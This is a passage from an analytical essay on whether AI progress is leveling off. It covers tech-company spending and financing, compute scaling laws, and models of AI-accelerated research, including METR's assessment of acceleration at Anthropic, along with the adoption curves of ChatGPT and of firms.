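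Revenue would have to grow almost as fast. If the equipment lasts five years, the length of one of Anthropic's chip leases, replacing what the companies bought between 2026 and 2030 would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, before electricity, staff or profit. Their cloud businesses, which rent out much of this computing power, took in about $110 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $440 billion a year. To cover that cost, cloud revenue would have to grow sevenfold in four years, or 63% a year. It grew by at least 55% over the past year, so the target isn't absurd, but much of this revenue has nothing to do with AI, and such growth usually gets harder as a business gets larger.

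Investors have started to worry. The market value of the largest technology companies fell by almost $900 billion after their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of minus $45.2 billion that quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in the same article. Microsoft had $18.6 billion, but the four companies together still spent more cash than they brought in. Love and Soper (2026) report in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* that the advertising and retail businesses that fund the spending are growing more slowly, partly because AI products draw customers away from them.

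Even so, nobody has announced a cut for 2027. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that Alphabet's finance chief expects its spending to rise significantly. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. That would be growth of at most 60% if the estimate covers the same four companies, and less if it covers additional ones.

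Borrowing can sustain growth for a while. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt that investors provided for an expansion Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the debt, $34.5 billion, pays for Google's AI chips. Broadcom, which helps make those chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that amount if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the $30 billion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

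That seems right for the next year or two, but it is less reassuring about a downturn, because the guarantors also depend on demand for AI. If AI revenue disappointed, Broadcom and Google would have to pay out just as their own sales weakened. The Information disagrees with Epoch AI and says capital is becoming the main bottleneck, though it gives less evidence.

Epoch AI's outlook has become more cautious. In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI still expected scaling to continue through 2030. In May 2026 it wrote that once the leading companies can no longer increase their share, fourfold growth would require spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considered that possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. The 2024 study has so far been right about what engineers could build,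 but it set aside the question of who pays, which now looks like the most important one.

A spending freeze wouldn't stop computing power from growing either. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the computing power a constant budget buys doubles in a little over two and a half years. The total stock of chips would also keep growing as long as companies bought more than they retired.

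### What more compute buys

A slowdown in compute matters for risk only through its effect on capability, and that depends on the stage of training. In pre-training, where a model learns to predict text, the usual relationship is a power law:

L = E + k · C^(−a).

L is the model's prediction error, C is the compute, E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, and k and a are constants. If a were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the remaining removable error. Each increase therefore removes less error than the one before, and the error levels off at E. But small reductions in error can accompany large gains in capability, so capability need not level off when the error does.

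For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-curve fits better. Their formula for the share of test problems a model solves is

R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

R0 is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. If B is 1, a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% solves 40% of the problems at Cmid, 56% with ten times that compute, and just under 60% with a hundred times. If compute grows exponentially, the share solved follows an ordinary logistic curve over time. At fourfold growth a year, this model goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain in about three years.

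*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that the work behind the formula took over 400,000 hours of chip time. But the ceiling, A, applies only to one model, one training recipe and one set of problems. The survey reports that a larger model matched and then passed a smaller one with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute. An engineer can use A to choose between recipes, but it isn't an estimate of where AI levels off.

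The ceiling is also hard to detect in advance. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler rule in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the data almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99, because the plateau usually appears only after far more training than most researchers can afford. Predictions up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but more erratic in coding and planning. At fourfold annual growth, compute doubles in six months, so these predictions reach six months ahead.

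### The cost of longer reasoning

Developers can also use more compute when running a model, by letting it reason for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes a shift from scaling pre-training to scaling inference, the compute used to run a model. This shift is the basis of his case that progress will slow appreciably from 2027.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his reasoning. Reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, so users pay for the gain again each time they run the model. Scaling up the training also improves scores slowly. In charts that OpenAI published with o1, a hundredfold increase in reasoning raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. The second gain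 is about half the first, so matching the first through training would take two hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times as much training. Developers could afford this while reinforcement learning was a small part of their costs. Once it is a large part, the main option left is to scale up longer reasoning, which costs money on every task.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether the growth in METR's time horizons depends on rising costs. By his figures, for each hour a task would take a human, GPT-5 cost about $13 on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. If that pattern held, it would often be cheaper to give a person the longest tasks an agent could do.

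Epoch AI accepts much of this but replies that the cost of any given capability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same, at a third of the cost, even though each token was more expensive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it costs $500 two years later. The estimate may overstate how fast costs fall, since small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work. Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because it is based on a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis and dates from a time when OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient.

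Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, addressed this more directly by comparing the agents' costs on METR's tasks with what people would cost. From one leading model to the next, the AI's cost at its 50% horizon has not risen as a fraction of the human cost. With spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains the disagreement. A task that takes a person ten times as long will also take an agent more steps, but that doesn't make the agent worse value. Longer reasoning is driving the progress only if the AI's cost rises relative to the human cost.

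This is strong evidence against the idea that METR's trend results from increasingly expensive reasoning. It is less relevant to Ord's other point, about the returns to reinforcement learning once it takes up most of a training budget, and the slowdown he predicts isn't due until 2027.

### From slower compute to slower capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built the clearest model of how a compute slowdown would reach the time horizon. It starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms get the same result from less hardware, so they work like extra chips. The horizon is a power of effective compute, with an exponent of about 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. In terms of growth rates,

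horizon growth = 0.454 × (compute growth + algorithmic growth).

Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. Compute growing fourfold a year contributes 1.39, and the model's estimate for algorithms, about 3.5-fold a year, contributes 1.27. Multiplying the sum by 0.454 gives 1.2, so the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year. That is a doubling every seven months, which matches METR's original estimate.

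On these figures, algorithms account for 48% of the growth and compute for the rest. But the 95% range for algorithmic progress is wide, from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, so the share from algorithms could be anywhere from a third to nearly three quarters.

How much a slowdown in compute would hurt depends on where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find them by running experiments, and that compute for experiments is what holds them back:

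dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ.

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. The positive constant β represents ideas getting harder to find, and λ is the return to more experiments. If E grows exponentially, A settles into exponential growth at λ/β times the rate of E. The horizon then grows in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

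Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. If progress depends instead on the ideas and labour of researchers, human or artificial, it could continue with little extra compute. When they added human researchers to the equation, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%. In the extreme case where algorithms improved independently of compute, the cut would be only 26%.

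If the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's November 2026 figures indicate, and algorithms still account for 48% of its growth, the formula gives these doubling times.

| Compute growth | If algorithms depend on compute | If algorithms don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourfold a year | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Twofold a year | 7.2 months | 4.9 months |
| None | keeps lengthening | 7.5 months |

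Even in the bottom left entry, where E is constant, A never stops growing. The equation makes it grow as a power of time, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. A ceiling would require something else, such as a limit to how good algorithms can get or a type of task on which more compute doesn't help.

The evidence for the power law is modest. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. On a logarithmic chart, the horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude (R² = 0.906), but flattened somewhat at the top. Part of the flattening seems to come from Meta's use of the same amount of training text for every size of Llama, and correcting for this raised R² to 0.949. A curve that bends downward fits better still, with an R² of 0.972,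 so returns to compute may be falling.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and delays the same horizon at 80% success by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute are falling, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

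These dates already look too late. GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about one working week in September 2026, and the horizon has been growing tenfold a year while compute at the leading companies grew about fourfold. The formula would give tenfold growth only if algorithms improved about 40-fold a year. More likely, reinforcement learning changed the relationship, so proportional growth looks like a poor description of the past two years. The model could still prove right about the next few years if growth falls back towards what compute allows once developers can no longer expand reinforcement learning faster than their total budgets. Kwa and colleagues expected a milder slowdown, with more work on algorithms partly offsetting the limits on compute.

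The date of the slowdown matters as much as its size. Starting from 40-hour tasks in September 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months leads to tasks of about 2,000 hours, a working year, in May 2028. If the doubling time lengthened to 7.2 months at the start, AI would reach year-long tasks in early 2030. A compute slowdown that began only in 2029 would not change the May 2028 date.

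## When AI speeds up AI research

A slowdown in compute would matter less if AI systems took over the search for better algorithms, because each improved system would help build the next one sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes the end point as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic said that AI had not reached that point, but that its engineers were already shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Code is only one input to research, though, so that increase might make models improve only slightly faster.

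### Faster growth below a ceiling

On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the start. Feedback can change that. Suppose the growth rate rises in proportion to the level already reached, as in hyperbolic growth, but a ceiling K still exists:

dN/dt = cN²(1 − N/K).

The percentage growth rate is now cN(1 − N/K). As N grows, the factor cN raises the rate and the factor (1 − N/K) lowers it. The next table gives each curve's percentage growth rate as a multiple of its rate at 1% of the ceiling.

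| Share of the ceiling reached | Logistic curve | Curve with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 9 |

With feedback, growth keeps speeding up until N is halfway to the ceiling, when the line on a logarithmic chart starts to flatten. So someone can believe that AI is on an S-curve and still expect progress to be faster next year than this year. A burst of faster progress also doesn't show that the ceiling is far away.

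### Fully automated research on a fixed number of chips

Whether feedback is strong enough to do this depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Researchers usually study this by imagining that AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stops growing, so only software can improve. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all research done so far, yields r doublings of software performance.

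1. To double software performance, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each further doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one.
3. Software is now twice as good, so the same chips do twice as much research per month.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before, and if r is 1.2, it takes about 0.89 times as long. The table compares the results for these values, assuming the first doubling takes four months.

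| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for 5 doublings | 40 months | 20 months | 16 months |
| Time for 10 doublings | 214 months | 40 months | 25 months |

At r = 1.2, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 37 months. That can't happen, so r has to fall below 1 at some point, as researchers use up the possible improvements. Progress would speed up before that point and slow down after it, which makes a steep S-curve. At r = 0.7, progress never speeds up, but it doesn't stop either.

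Estimates of r, made by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort, fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates and adds its own.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
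| AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |

Another estimate in his list is only a range, from 1 to 4. Of the five estimates in the table, only the one for language models has a range entirely above 1.

These numbers are weak, and Tadepalli's is a good example. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so r, the ratio of their growth rates, is barely above 1. His most direct evidence is how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions has fallen, which other researchers inferred from the prices of models that anyone can download. That evidence alone would give an r of 1.36, but he averages it with three estimates from the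 training of models, which lowers r to 1.07. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, which would give an r of about 1.6 to 2.4 after allowing for cheaper hardware. The staff numbers are also weak because they come from the total headcount at OpenAI and other AI companies, which includes many people who don't do research.

Research also requires compute for experiments. AI companies had much more compute each year while their software was improving, so crediting all the improvement to extra staff overestimates r. If experiments mattered as much as labour and the compute for them grew fourfold a year, Tadepalli's r would fall from 1.07 to about 0.8.

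The shortage of experiments would also weaken the feedback. If labour and experiments matter equally and the number of chips is fixed, twice as many AI researchers produce only about 1.4 times as much research. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if r exceeds 2, instead of 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the last. Better algorithms could offset some of this by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, but nobody knows by how much.

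### Two kinds of improvement

Another problem with using the single number r is that it treats research labour as one quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

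His alternative separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, progress is self-reinforcing only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but research is still held up by the tasks that only people can do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

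The condition on efficiency is the familiar one, that r exceeds 1. The condition on capability is

k · s · g / ((1 − σ) · R) > 1.

Here g is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, s is the share of that growth that comes from software instead of extra compute, and R is the growth rate of research effort. σ describes how easily progress on one research task makes up for a lack of progress on another, and k describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from the lengths of 96 METR tasks, so each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. AI never does all of the research in this model, but runaway progress is still possible if the human share shrinks fast enough.

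With his central values, the left-hand side of the capability condition is 3.45, well above 1. He then varied all the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs. In another 37%, capability met its condition but efficiency was too slow. In the remaining 14%, capability was too slow, and in about half of those runs efficiency was too. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it was the lower of the two in 80% of the runs.

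That conclusion depends on a generous reading of the time horizon. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, so their lengths may be a poor guide to how AI researchers spend their working hours. Tadepalli also says it doesn't matter whether he uses the horizon at 50% or 80% success, because METR found that both double at the same rate, but on OpenAI's real research tasks the 80% horizon seemed to double only about every 19 months. With that crude estimate, his formula gives about 0.8 instead of 3.45, which makes capability an obstacle too.

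Cunningham and colleagues (2026) also distinguish capability from efficiency. According to Tadepalli, they focus on directly measuring how AI progress responds to each, while he derives the responses from a model of research tasks. He says his method requires more assumptions but makes better use of historical data. It leaves out the shortage of compute for experiments and training, and including that would presumably lower the 49%.

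### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these estimates use data from years when people did nearly all the research. The best outside evidence on what happens once AI does much of it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, internal data on training compute, headcount and benchmark scores, and about 15 interviews with staff.

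METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, METR judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

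METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of it, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant, but KSL's article on the assessment reports that they described "signs of life" suggesting AI could soon make important contributions on its own.

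METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, of compute for training or experiments, or of ideas for better algorithms. It found no significant obstacle. If progress were close to leveling off, signs of it ought to appear inside a company before they appear in public scores. But METR's view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its finding.

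The 1.9 estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 using other reasonable analyses. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

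Much also depends on models that nobody outside the company can test. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

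The staff's own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, people using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR calls these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and because one person's speed-up isn't the same as the company's. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had already objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing.

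METR lists reasons why it may be overestimating or underestimating the acceleration. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so progress on other work may have sped up less. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and further automation could raise them more.

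Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

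Anthropic's other documents support the same conclusion. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version of the same report had a central estimate just below 2, and one of its indicators implied 1.97, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. According to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, the company told investors on 2 November that it might soon reach this threshold, and on 10 November that they should treat it as reached.

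These statements aren't independent confirmation, since they come from the same internal data that METR saw. They also cover expected progress, not only progress already made. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* that in the 2 November filing, Anthropic cited expectations about future models and admitted that it had failed to notice past accelerations until they happened. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that it is speeding up. Still, METR had no such interest, and Mowshowitz notes that its team hadn't anticipated a substantial acceleration.

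### What a doubled pace would imply

A doubling is much less than the staff's 12-fold estimate, but the two may be compatible. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, infers how much researchers have sped up from the pace of progress.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's figures, she uses a factor of 2 to 3.
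2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Today's speed-up may therefore have to be around 10 times.

Cotra notes that this is close to the 12 times that staff report. The match is less impressive than it looks, given METR's view of those polls. Anyone who doubts that researchers are working at ten times their old speed also has reason to doubt that AI has doubled the pace of progress. Even so, the calculation explains why people who study AI timelines reacted so strongly. It also shows how the acceleration could fade. If AI's help stopped growing, the shortage of easy ideas would gradually slow progress again.

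The biggest public change of mind came from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. That is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

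They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Previously, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods give the following dates.

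| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| A straight line through AI's recent gains in choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| The rising speed-up of research per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
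| An exponential through the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |

The five methods' agreement on these dates is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because most of them draw on METR's report, Anthropic's own data or both. The earliest date is the most fragile. It comes from a model that gave the present situation a very low probability, and filtering the model's runs to match that situation keeps only the most explosive ones. When Lifland and colleagues also required AI's speed-up to have been just 1.2 in May 2026, the model's dates became later. They wrote the update quickly, warn that it may contain errors, and haven't settled on why their old model was wrong.

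Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion two months earlier, in a September 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion. He accepts that AI already helps improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

To see what such a number could mean, suppose each unit of progress that people make leads to s extra units through better AI assistance, those lead to s² more, and so on. The total is 1 + s + s² + …, which equals 1/(1 − s) when s is below 1, so the loop speeds up progress by a fixed multiple. If s reaches 1, the sum has no limit and progress sustains itself. The next table compares Naam's range with METR's, assuming that AI causes 80% of the acceleration at the low end too.

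| Estimate | Speed-up due to AI | s | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naam | 1.11 to 1.25 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 to 10 times |
| METR's low end (1.3) | 1.24 | 0.19 | about 5 times |
| METR's central estimate, as AI Futures reads it | 1.7 | 0.41 | about 2.4 times |

On this reading, METR's central estimate is too high to match Naam's figure, but the low end of its range fits. Neither implies that the loop would run away at its current strength. AI can double the pace of progress without the pace rising further, in which case capability grows along a steeper exponential until something else limits it. This calculation assumes that s stays constant, however. AI Futures expects s to rise as AI takes over more of the work, whereas Naam expects diminishing returns to prevent a runaway loop unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough.

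Naam's main evidence is that AI does little research unaided. Without help, OpenAI's models finished only 86% of research tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. In Anthropic's figures, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but carried out none entirely by itself. Naam expects superhuman performance in fields where a machine can check every answer, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, but he doubts that this will carry over to judgement in general.

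That fits the earlier test on two unpublished AI papers, where agents could do most of the tasks but dropped good ideas. If progress depends mainly on choosing the right questions, automating the other 90% of the work speeds up progress at most tenfold, and by less if experiments are slow. The last few tasks to be automated may matter most, which is also the main weakness in using task counts to forecast an explosion.

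The weakness in Naam's case is its timing. He wrote before METR's report, relied partly on OpenAI data from the first seven months of 2026, and concentrated on what AI does alone. METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mostly by assisting people, which can greatly speed up progress even if AI completes no project entirely on its own.

### Results that would separate the forecasts

The most useful number to watch is the pace of progress. Take the version in which AI's speed-up was 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. In May 2027, the speed-up will still be about 1.7 if the loop has settled, 2.2 if the speed-up keeps rising by the same amount every six months, and about 3.5 if the part above 1 keeps growing by the same factor, as it would in a compounding loop. A figure below 1.7 would suggest that ideas are running out faster than AI can make up for it. An estimate with METR's present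 range of error could probably distinguish 1.7 from 3.5, but not 1.7 from 2.2.

A second test is whether other developers with similar models also speed up, as they should if AI assistance is the cause. The Google and OpenAI indexes described earlier show no clear sign of this yet, though both companies may have unreleased models that would show faster progress, as Anthropic did. If their progress is still close to the old rate in mid-2027, something specific to Anthropic would better explain METR's result.

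How reliably AI completes real research tasks should be the clearest test between Naam's forecast and AI Futures'. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents had an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. If replacing human researchers requires the same reliability on tasks that take a working week, that horizon has to grow 150-fold. To do that by the end of 2027, it would have to double about every two months, but OpenAI's recent figures imply a doubling time of roughly 19 months. A slow rise would make the faster forecasts much harder to defend, though it wouldn't completely rule them out, because a superhuman AI researcher might manage with lower reliability if it could easily check and repeat its own work.

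Tadepalli thinks the most important thing to measure is how quickly leading models get more efficient at a fixed task. By his estimate, an explosion requires the compute needed for the same result to fall by a factor of more than about 2.4 a year, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. AI companies presumably already have good data on this, since METR saw Anthropic's internal efficiency figures.

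## How the spread of AI use differs from the growth of capability

An AI company can use a better model in its own research the day the model is ready, but most other organisations take far longer to change how they work. The number of possible users is finite, so adoption must also follow some kind of S-curve.

### The Bass model

In 1969 Frank Bass published what became the standard formula for the spread of a new product:

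dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

F is the share of eventual users who have already adopted the product. The bracket (1 − F) is the share who haven't, and growth slows as it shrinks, just as in the logistic curve. The bracket (p + qF) is the rate at which those remaining people adopt. The constant p covers people who would adopt regardless of what others did, for example because they saw an advertisement. The term qF covers people who copy existing users, so it grows as the product spreads. If p is zero, the formula becomes the logistic curve, but then adoption can't start from zero users because there is nobody to copy.

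Typical yearly values are about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, which give this curve.

| Years after launch | Share who have adopted | Joining per year on their own | Joining per year by imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 9% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 23% | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| 6 | 44% | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 65% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 81% | 0.6% | 5.8% |

Adoption is fastest a little over six years after launch, when 46% of eventual users have joined. But nobody knows in advance how many eventual users there will be.

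### ChatGPT's users

OpenAI launched its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the weekly user numbers OpenAI has announced since 2023, and the table compares them with two Bass curves. One has a ceiling of 2 billion users and unusually strong imitation (p = 0.03, q = 1). The other has a ceiling of 5 billion users and the typical values of p and q above.

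| Date | Reported weekly users (millions) | Ceiling of 2 billion | Ceiling of 5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | 100 | 100 | 179 |
| December 2024 | 300 | 332 | 425 |
| Late 2025 | 800 (October) | 759 | 753 |
| December 2026 | over 1,200 | 1,276 | 1,166 |
| November 2028 | – | 1,867 | 2,196 |
| November 2030 | – | 1,982 | 3,259 |

The lower curve fits the early years better, but both curves come within about 6% of the last two reported figures. They also give almost the same number for November 2027, around 1.66 billion, so another year of data may not show which ceiling is closer to the truth. The comparison is rough because the Bass model counts everyone who has ever adopted a product, while the number of weekly users also falls when people stop using it.

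User growth has also been uneven. Between the end of March and October 2025, the number of weekly ChatGPT users rose by about 8% a month. Over the next eleven months or so, to the end of August 2026, it rose by only 2% a month. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю*, reported in July that ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users about seven months later than OpenAI had planned. An S-curve fitted that summer would probably have had a ceiling not far above a billion.

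Then growth jumped to almost 10% a month. On 2 November an OpenAI manager gave a figure of 1.2 billion users, up 200 million in two months according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Some of that gain may be rounding, since "over a billion" in August could have meant 1.05 billion. OpenAI also chooses which numbers to publish. In June it announced a billion monthly users, a less demanding count, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

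Yearly comparisons are less sensitive to this. ChatGPT's weekly users more than tripled between October 2024 and October 2025, then grew by about 50% in the following year. So the percentage growth rate has fallen sharply, as it would on an S-curve, even though ChatGPT added roughly 400 million users in the latest year.

### Firms

Adoption by firms is harder to follow because the US Census Bureau changed the question in its business survey. The older question asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. The newer question asks about AI in any business function, so it also counts firms that use a chatbot only for marketing. On that question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal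 Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, it would double in a little over two years. Joining the two series would produce a sudden jump caused mostly by the new wording.

Large companies say they are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. If that share followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, it would pass half in spring 2027 and reach 90% around the end of 2030. This forecast rests on only two survey results, and the true ceiling may be lower. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

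### Use per customer

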